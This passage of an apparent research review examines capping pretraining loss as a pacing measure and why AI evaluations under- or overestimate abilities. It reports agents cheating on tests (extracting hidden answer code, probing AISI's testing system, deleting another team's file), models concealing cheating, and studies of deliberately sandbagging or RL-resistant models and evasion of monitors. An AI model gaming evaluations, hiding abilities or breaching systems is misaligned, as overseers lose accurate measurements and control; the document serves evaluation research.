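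Kaplan's examples probably exaggerate how much post-training usually adds, because they span the period when companies introduced reasoning models, an unusually large step. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the index rose at a rate of 15 points a year with almost no change in loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the rate was about 24 points a year.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the contribution from reasoning models alone. It uses 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because their weights are public, Ivanov could measure every base model's loss on the same text. A linear equation based on that loss and the model's release date explained 90% of the variation in the finished models' Epoch scores.

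At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval: 35% to 75%). This comparison covers only open-weight models. Ivanov found similar results on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. This weakens the objection that OpenAI tested on code, though open-weight developers may not have shifted towards code as much as OpenAI did.

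If the estimate applied to the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. An improvement that now takes 12 months would take about 23, or from 16 to 34 given the interval. Ivanov stresses that the estimate may not apply, especially under a real cap, when post-training and extra inference compute would be the only ways left to improve.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Under a cap, companies would move their best researchers and most of their computers to post-training, which would probably make it advance faster than it did in Ivanov's data. But some of the 6.9 points may come from developers of open-weight models training on answers from stronger closed models, and this source of improvement would shrink if a cap held back the closed models as well. Training for popular benchmarks could also have inflated the estimate.

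### How a company could cheat

Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit on how low it may go would give them a reason to report a high one, which is easy to do. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, which Ivanov also uses. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing one. Since −ln 0 is infinite, the model's average loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

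An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could do the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose a model with a true loss of 0.70 learns to give 1% of the tokens in a test a probability 1,000 times too low. Its average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07, to 0.77. The model still predicts the other 99% of tokens as well as before, and a little more training could probably repair the rest.

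To catch this, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. But the auditors would then need to be good at elicitation, which measuring loss was supposed to make unnecessary. Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. For example, a company might have good reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, even though that could raise the ordinary loss.

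In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies could surely increase perplexity with only a trivial loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple. Both can be right, since the example above takes only one hidden adjustment, but a company would have to make it deliberately and keep everyone who knew about it quiet.

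### Would a cap make AI safer?

Kaplan's third drawback applies even if every company is honest. A company barred from improving its pretraining will spend more on reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes the reply that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to think so is that a model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its developer never intended, an incentive that a model trained only to predict text doesn't have.

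Larsen and colleagues think that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. They also worry that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods during the pause without using them, and that a company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly.

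They still support the idea, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it. Slower progress would allow more time, and companies could add limits on post-training later. They would support the agreement much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit computation.

Kaplan objects to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal already refers to "other measurements", so their positions are closer than they seem. They would still have to agree on how much weight to give loss, because a company ahead in reinforcement learning would prefer a limit on pretraining, and a company ahead in pretraining would prefer a limit on reinforcement learning.

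### Comparing one company with another

A common limit also requires figures that are comparable across companies, and at present they are not. The simplest problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict.

Imagine two models that are equally good at predicting a passage of 1,000 characters, with a total loss of 250 each:

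| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 350 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Loss per character | 0.25 | 0.25 |

B seems far ahead on loss per token. The difference of 0.29 is larger than all the progress OpenAI reported between GPT-3.5 and the 0.76 model. Measuring loss per character instead removes the difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction to compare models from different developers.

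OpenAI's own graph may have the same problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. New tokenizers usually pack more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI made no correction, the graph may understate how much GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 and make progress before 2026 look slightly flatter than it was.

The test data is a harder problem because each company measures loss on its own private code. As a result, oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not the levels. Even the slopes depend on the tokenizer. If A and B improved equally, B's loss per token would fall 29% more slowly. The tokenizer would not affect the ratio between a company's newer and older rates, such as METR's factor of seven.

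Private data helps to prevent memorisation, as with METR's private tasks, but outsiders then have to trust the reported number. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies. The third party could, as Ivanov did, use only text written after the models' training data ended. It would have to keep collecting new text, and each company would have to let it test the base model, which users of the finished product normally cannot access.

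### No human level and no known floor

Nobody can say where people belong on this scale. Researchers could ask volunteers to bet on the next token, but the result would be a poor measure of intelligence. People rarely practise guessing the next word of a stranger's program, and they would probably lose to models that are much worse than them at most kinds of work. A loss of 0.76 therefore can't usefully be called above or below human level, and testers still need tasks to compare a model with people.

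The scale also has an unknown lower limit. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a file, so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. 杨 reports Pachocki's warning that, near this limit, a tiny fall in loss could bring a huge increase in intelligence.

Equal reductions in loss can remove very different shares of the avoidable error, depending on the floor. Loss falls by 0.08 both from 0.99 to 0.91 and from 0.76 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.60, the first reduction removes 21% of the avoidable error and the second removes half. If the floor is 0.30, they remove 12% and 17%. A regulator who spaced successive loss limits evenly could therefore be allowing a much larger jump in ability each time.

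Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's graph. OpenAI learned afterwards that 0.76 was associated with open mathematical problems. If companies set a limit now, at 0.70 for instance, they would have to base it on a general expectation that something important will happen near that level. That may be a good enough reason for caution, but a government could not use it to explain which danger it is preventing.

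### What Kaplan would measure instead

Anthropic proposes combining several measures. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan's reply discusses placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals don't include this.

Such measures would count the gains from reinforcement learning, and they are closer to what governments fear. They also bring back the elicitation problem, because a low score on evading monitoring could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to elicit it.

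If a company's new base model has a much lower prediction loss than the last one but its test scores hardly move, the testers should suspect that their tests are too easy or their elicitation is too weak. GPT-4.5 could have raised this suspicion in early 2025. It had a lower loss than o3 but a much lower index score, which suggested that reasoning training might still improve it a lot.

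## Why do evaluations miss abilities that a system has?

A low score like GPT-4.5's can mean that a model lacks an ability, but it can also result from how the testers ran the test. They may have written a weak prompt, left out a useful tool, stopped the model too early or tested a version that refuses to answer. A model might also underperform on purpose, but ordinary mistakes and limits on access and time are enough to hide a lot of ability. Other faults make a model look more capable than it is.

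### Weak prompts, missing tools and poor scaffolds

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten extra points on a quiz, so it is hard to say which testing mistake costs the most. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, training computation:

1. Record the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
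2. Add a technique, such as a better prompt or a new tool, and record the higher score.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that developers would need to reach the higher score without the technique.

**Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C**

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It had 6.7 billion parameters but beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation, so the gain from the tools was more than 20. Davidson and colleagues' other estimates include:

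| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | Unchanged |
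| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and were not highly confident in any single one. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so asking a model to do so probably adds much less than it did in 2023.

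Prompts and scaffolds still matter for agents, partly because an agent may give up early. In *Agents are under-elicited*, researchers gave an agent a task and let it improve its work over many attempts, using feedback from a judge model. The agent could request up to 10,000 judgements, but it stopped after about 2,600 on average and had a final score of 0.47. With better prompts and a procedure for handing over work, it used about 9,800 and scored 0.85. It also learned more from each judgement, so persistence explains only part of the gain.

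A tester who reads only the final score can't tell whether an agent stopped early or reached the limit of its ability, but the unused three-quarters of the budget strongly suggests that it stopped early.

### Too little computation

Most testers cap the number of tokens an agent may use, because long runs cost money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular studied how these caps affect performance on hacking tasks. Larger budgets had rarely helped older models, which lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

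Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If a company's threshold were 20%, testing with only 2 million tokens would miss that the model could exceed it.

The larger budget was fairly cheap, averaging about $10 per run, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. But the budget may still have been too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch.

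The gain from a larger budget varies a lot between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They also let each model submit up to 999 answers per run:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
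| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Computation still matters on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. Testers already allow many tokens on them, and AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, the usual budget is tiny, yet the models gained almost nothing from a larger one. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model that gives medical advice has no comparable way to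 check its answers.

The FrontierMath figure is quite uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is between one and two more problems solved. The scoring was also generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The higher figures are therefore most relevant to people who can recognise a correct answer, such as hackers, who can usually see whether an attack has worked.

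### One model, two time horizons

In AISI's hacking tests, a model's measured time horizon at 80% reliability rose with no change to the model. AISI recorded how many tokens the model had used by the time it solved each task. It then applied different token budgets, counting a task as solved only if the model had finished within the budget.

The model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the token cut-off increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. The weights were the same, and the longer horizon came entirely from letting the model continue.

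A sixfold increase in the horizon is about 2.6 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon of the best models on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. Results from the smaller budget therefore underestimated the models by about 12 months of progress, and a government that used those results to decide when to act would have reacted that much later.

Token caps affect the longest tasks most. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is enough for the short tasks but ends many of the long ones before the agent could have finished. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

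Low token caps also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every five months with the smaller cap, it would double about every three months with the larger one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On mathematics and expert knowledge, they were not clearly more efficient with tokens.

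### Refusals

A tester who uses the public version of a model may measure its safeguards instead of its abilities. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports that a single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time.

Refusals are harder to notice when a model refuses only some of the questions. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 biology questions and answers 80% of the others correctly. Its score is 48%, which looks like mediocre knowledge unless someone counts the refusals separately.

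Testers with enough access can turn the safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, tested with their safeguards off, solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. They might have done much worse with the safeguards on, and that result would have been a poor guide to what someone who stole the weights could do.

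Developers can also test versions of the model from different points in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests of several versions without safety training. Some did better on weapons-related questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic used the highest score that any version reached. An outside tester who received only the final version could have missed some of these abilities.

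### Broken tasks

Sometimes a model fails because the task is broken. For example, the instructions may leave out a file, or the scoring program may reject a correct answer because of its format. AISI warns that such bugs can make a pass rate understate what an agent could do in practice, and it increasingly reads the full record of each run to find them.

Counting runs spoiled by a software fault as failures can greatly distort results. In Starace's tests on GAIA, it halved the measured difference between one model's best and worst scaffolds. Time limits can also distort results. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each response and repeated any run that reached the limit. Otherwise, a slow connection could have looked like a lack of ability.

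Broken tasks lower the scores of very good models the most. If 5 of 100 tasks are broken and impossible to solve, a weak model that solves 20% of the rest scores 19%, which is one point too low. A perfect model scores 95%, and a tester might conclude that it still can't do the hardest tasks.

METR (2024) advises testers to sort failures by whether better elicitation could fix them. An agent that uses a tool in the wrong format should count differently from one that understands the task, tries sensible approaches and still fails.

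### Limited access and limited time

Many outside testers can send a model prompts but can't train it further, or fine-tune it, even though fine-tuning is cheap for anyone who has the weights. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computation that trained GPT-4 at about $50 million, so at that scale fine-tuning would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. In one example, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text cost about 10% of the original training but improved mathematics scores as much as a 67-fold increase in training computation would have.

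A model may also need some fine-tuning before a test can measure its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that benchmarking a model early in its development might not be informative. A low score at that stage could mean only that the model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

Testers also have limited time. Gray Swan lists five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026. A tester with enough computers can run hundreds of tasks at once, but improving the set-up takes several rounds of running the tasks, reading what went wrong, and changing the prompt or scaffold. If each round takes two days, a ten-day testing period allows only five rounds.

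There is less evidence about how much ability testers miss when testing periods are short. Measuring this would require giving similar teams different amounts of time with the same model, and none of the studies described here did that. The METR (2024) experiments come close. They measured how much agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 improved with further training by OpenAI and with a modest amount of extra elicitation work. METR's example protocol includes a safety margin for gains of this kind.

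### Why the gap grows after a test

A published score stays the same, but people keep finding better ways to use the model. AISI lists several changes that can justify a new test:

- The developer adds a tool, such as web search, or lets the model read longer documents.
- The developer starts to let customers fine-tune the model.
- Someone else releases a new scaffold for agents.
- Users discover a new way to draw out an ability or get around a safeguard.

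Under the formal definition of capability, these changes add methods to the set *B*, so the best score within the budget can rise. The scaffold that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting buffer overflows was one such method.

Falling prices have the same effect even if nobody invents anything. If the price of tokens halves in a year, an attacker can buy twice as many for the same money, which would add about 5 percentage points to the success rate in AISI's example. After three such years, the same model's success rate would be about 16 points higher on the same budget.

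Davidson and colleagues expected developers to keep finding new techniques and combining them. In one case, combining fine-tuning on cleaned data with a majority vote among many answers gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. But such gains are often limited to a narrow range of tasks, and they must eventually stop. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget, so cheaper tokens alone would improve their scores very little.

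Missed abilities matter most for models whose weights are public. A company that runs its own model can retest it when a new scaffold appears, then add safeguards or withdraw it, but it can't change or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Scores that are too high

A model can also score above its capability, most simply because it has seen the questions before. If a model would get 50% of questions right without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it scores 60%. Developers search their training data for test questions, but they can make mistakes. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzles. It later found that it had also trained on the public test questions, and replaced a chart of scores on them with scores on a set the model had not seen.

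Agents with web access can look up the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI caught models doing this. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents searched a software project's history and found information about later versions of the code.

Agents have found many ways to cheat besides looking up answers. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report on the results (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of these attempts affected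 its published results.

Gray Swan measures cheating on ordinary office and software tasks. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rates from December 2026:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
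| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test has only 25 scenarios, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models mean little. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. The same automatic scoring could therefore be nearly accurate for one model and badly misleading for another. These rates don't show how much any capability score is inflated, because that depends on whether the cheating worked and whether the testers noticed.

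### When cheating makes a result unusable

METR usually counts cheating as failure. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives estimates of the time horizon with cheating counted as failure and as success, and R&D World reports a third, which leaves those runs out:

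| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as success is too generous, because the model didn't do the work. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

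Cheating can therefore hide ability as well as exaggerate it. The 11.3-hour figure is best read as a lower bound, provided METR's reviewers caught all the successful cheating. METR would need to rerun the tasks with the loopholes closed to learn whether the model could have done them without cheating.

The wording of a test also affects how much agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told teams of agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Scaffolds in which many agents share their work may draw out more ability, but they are particularly vulnerable to this problem because one agent's shortcut can spread to the rest and invalidate the whole result.

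### Telling a real success from a false one

To look for cheating, evaluators can keep some tests hidden from the agent, check whether it edited the test files, or have people or another AI model read the record of its actions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared automatic methods on programming problems where cheating was easy. An AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little.

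Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Researchers can also give a model an impossible task, so that any apparent success must be false. NIST describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on most such tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in its own tests, and thinks how developers train a model matters more. Gray Swan's results fit AISI's view better, since some of the most capable models cheated least.

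The main doubt is about cheating that nobody recognises. AISI uses an AI monitor to search for suspicious runs, and estimates how many the monitor misses by testing it on examples that people have already found. That estimate would leave out any kind of cheating that both people and the monitor overlook. Reading the records by hand is slow, and AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to do it properly.

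Evaluators must also decide what counts as cheating. NIST counts a solution as invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood the rules, because the test then no longer measures what it was supposed to. This rule works well for ordinary software tasks but can be misleading in a test of hacking. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, the model would still have scored zero despite breaking into a real system.

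## How well do methods for drawing out ability work?

A tester who suspects that a score is too low can rewrite the prompt, let the model try many times, improve its scaffold or train it further. The first three methods need only ordinary access to the model. Further training is more powerful, but it requires the model's weights or a service through which the developer lets outsiders train it. Researchers have tested such methods by building models with a known but hidden ability and measuring how much of it each method recovers.

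### From better prompts to further training

The main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Method | Access needed | What the tester supplies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and worked examples | Ordinary use | Ideas and a few solved examples | Staff time |
| Many samples with selection | Ordinary use | A way to recognise the best answer | Computation for each extra sample |
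| A better scaffold | Ordinary use | Tools, software and practice tasks | Engineering time |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Weights or a training service | Correct solutions | Producing the solutions |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights or a training service | A reliable way to score answers | Computation for many attempts and repeated training |

Prompts are the least dependable of these methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. Even unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models, and different models responded to different prompts. A prompt that worked well on an older model may therefore do little for a new one.

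In 2024, METR compared the effects of training and scaffolds on GPT-4's performance. In a simple scaffold, the base model completed 5% of a varied set of 195 tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so testers can also accidentally lower a score through their choice of scaffold.

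METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to improve a model much once its developer had trained it well as an agent. This may no longer be true, given how much scaffolds and token budgets affect the scores of some recent models.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

With an ordinary model, a tester can see that a method raised the score but not how much ability is still missing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by deciding in advance what the model could do:

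1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do a task well.
2. They trained a much weaker model to attempt the same task.
3. They trained the capable model to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt, and to imitate the weaker model's poor answers otherwise.
4. They measured its score with the password, which gave the known ability.
5. They applied an elicitation method without using the password, and measured the score again.

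The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is:

**Recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)**

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 52% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one part of a task also tended to recover ability on the other parts, even when each part had its own password.

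The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their known ability. Adding more of these demonstrations did not help. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, the models remained far below their known ability even with good demonstrations, probably because they could not imitate them well.

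Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the model has to succeed sometimes to have something to reward. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64, which recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It did worse on mathematics, where the weaker model's answers were so poor that the locked model rarely found a correct solution. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

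If 10% of attempts succeed, a round of 640 produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the next training set. But if only 0.1% succeed, more than half of rounds produce no correct answers (0.999⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.53).

### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods on models with a password lock and on models that also had circuit-breaking, a kind of training that diverts a model's internal activity so that it stops producing coherent answers. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

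Le and colleagues show that steering had failed partly because of how researchers had done it. They set selected parts of the model's internal activity to the values those parts have when the model performs well, instead of adding an adjustment. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models. On three models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It did not work on a circuit-broken model.

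These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work for an evaluator, because it needs a record of the model performing well. With the password-locked models, Le and colleagues used the password to get one, which an evaluator could not do. But they also found that a record from school science questions could unlock hazardous knowledge. An evaluator might therefore need only a record from harmless questions, as long as the model hid its harmless and hazardous knowledge in the same way.

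*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested it on much larger models with 70 billion parameters. One team trained some models to underperform, and another had to work out which ones. The second team was allowed up to sixteen demonstrations per task but used only one, a successful attempt by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Fine-tuning on that one demonstration recovered the full hidden ability on the same task.

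Training on a different task was less reliable. A model called Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training it on one science question raised its score on hacking tasks by 17 percentage points. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking tasks, and training it on other tasks made no difference to its score on them. Training on the hacking tasks themselves would have revealed Oak's ability, but the team had only 80 hours of staff time, ran out before it could set this up, and never detected that Oak was underperforming.

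Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests also gave mixed results. Taylor and colleagues report that this training had recovered hidden ability in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but they saw no improvement in their own models. They point out that the training requests in the earlier studies were often much closer to the test questions.

A model can also resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions that would earn rewards. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this, and the models' abilities in biosecurity and AI research stayed hidden throughout reinforcement learning.

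### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

Training can also raise a score by teaching the model something new. In Taylor and colleagues' tic-tac-toe task, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen. With Oak, one demonstration raised the hacking score by about 36 points, while the password raised it by 13, so some of the gain probably came from newly learned ability or had nothing to do with the lock. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, which favours lucky results.

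Whether training revealed an ability or taught it matters most to someone who wants to know if the model could have used the ability without any training.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the difference in performance between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95% of it. Changes that small can't hold much new knowledge, so the base model must already have had most of the ability.

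*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test for a hidden behaviour that trains a random fraction of the parameters in both the suspect model and similar models that probably lack the behaviour. If the suspect model learns much more from the same small change, it probably had the behaviour already. Suitable comparison models may be hard to find for a model that is larger and more capable than any other.

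Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much information the model takes from the training examples. They record its prediction loss on each example just before it trains on that example, then subtract the loss that the finished model has on new examples:

**EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)**

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. For instance, two hypothetical models start with a loss of 2.0 and finish with 0.5 after training on 100 examples. The first reaches 0.5 after one example, so its excess description length (EDL) is 1.5 nats, or about 2 bits. The second improves steadily across all 100, so its EDL is about 75 nats, or 108 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second probably learned it from the examples.

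*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and finds that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. Fast improvement does not prove that a model already had the ability, because a model can also improve quickly just by learning the answer format.

### Do the results apply to real models?

Researchers deliberately made the models in these experiments underperform. A real model may do badly for other reasons, such as a poor strategy or a habit it picked up in training, and the same methods might not work as well on it.

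Redwood Research gives the best reason to expect demonstrations to work however a model learned to hold back. It argues that holding back is a simple habit, so a few examples should be enough to remove it, just as a few examples are enough to stop a model from refusing requests. If this is correct, the habit's origin shouldn't matter much. Demonstrations have unlocked models with both 18 million and 70 billion parameters, and they have also worked when the trigger was the format of the question instead of a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some small models with the lock from the start, and these needed only two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards.

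However, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. A real model might also lack a good strategy, which is harder to fix than a habit of holding back. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so training them to copy people could make them worse. Researchers also can't test whether a method would find an ability that nobody knows how to draw out, because they must first measure the ability they are going to hide.

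The supply of demonstrations seems to me the most important difference, and it depends on who is ahead.

The most successful experiments trained models on correct answers from a reference set or a stronger model, such as GPT-4 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The best model has no stronger model to learn from, and in some fields no person can teach it either. The results with Llama 7B suggest that weaker teachers would leave part of the ability hidden. Fine-tuning therefore gives good evidence about abilities that experts already have, such as known hacking techniques, but much weaker evidence about anything the model does better than its testers.

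### Good practice

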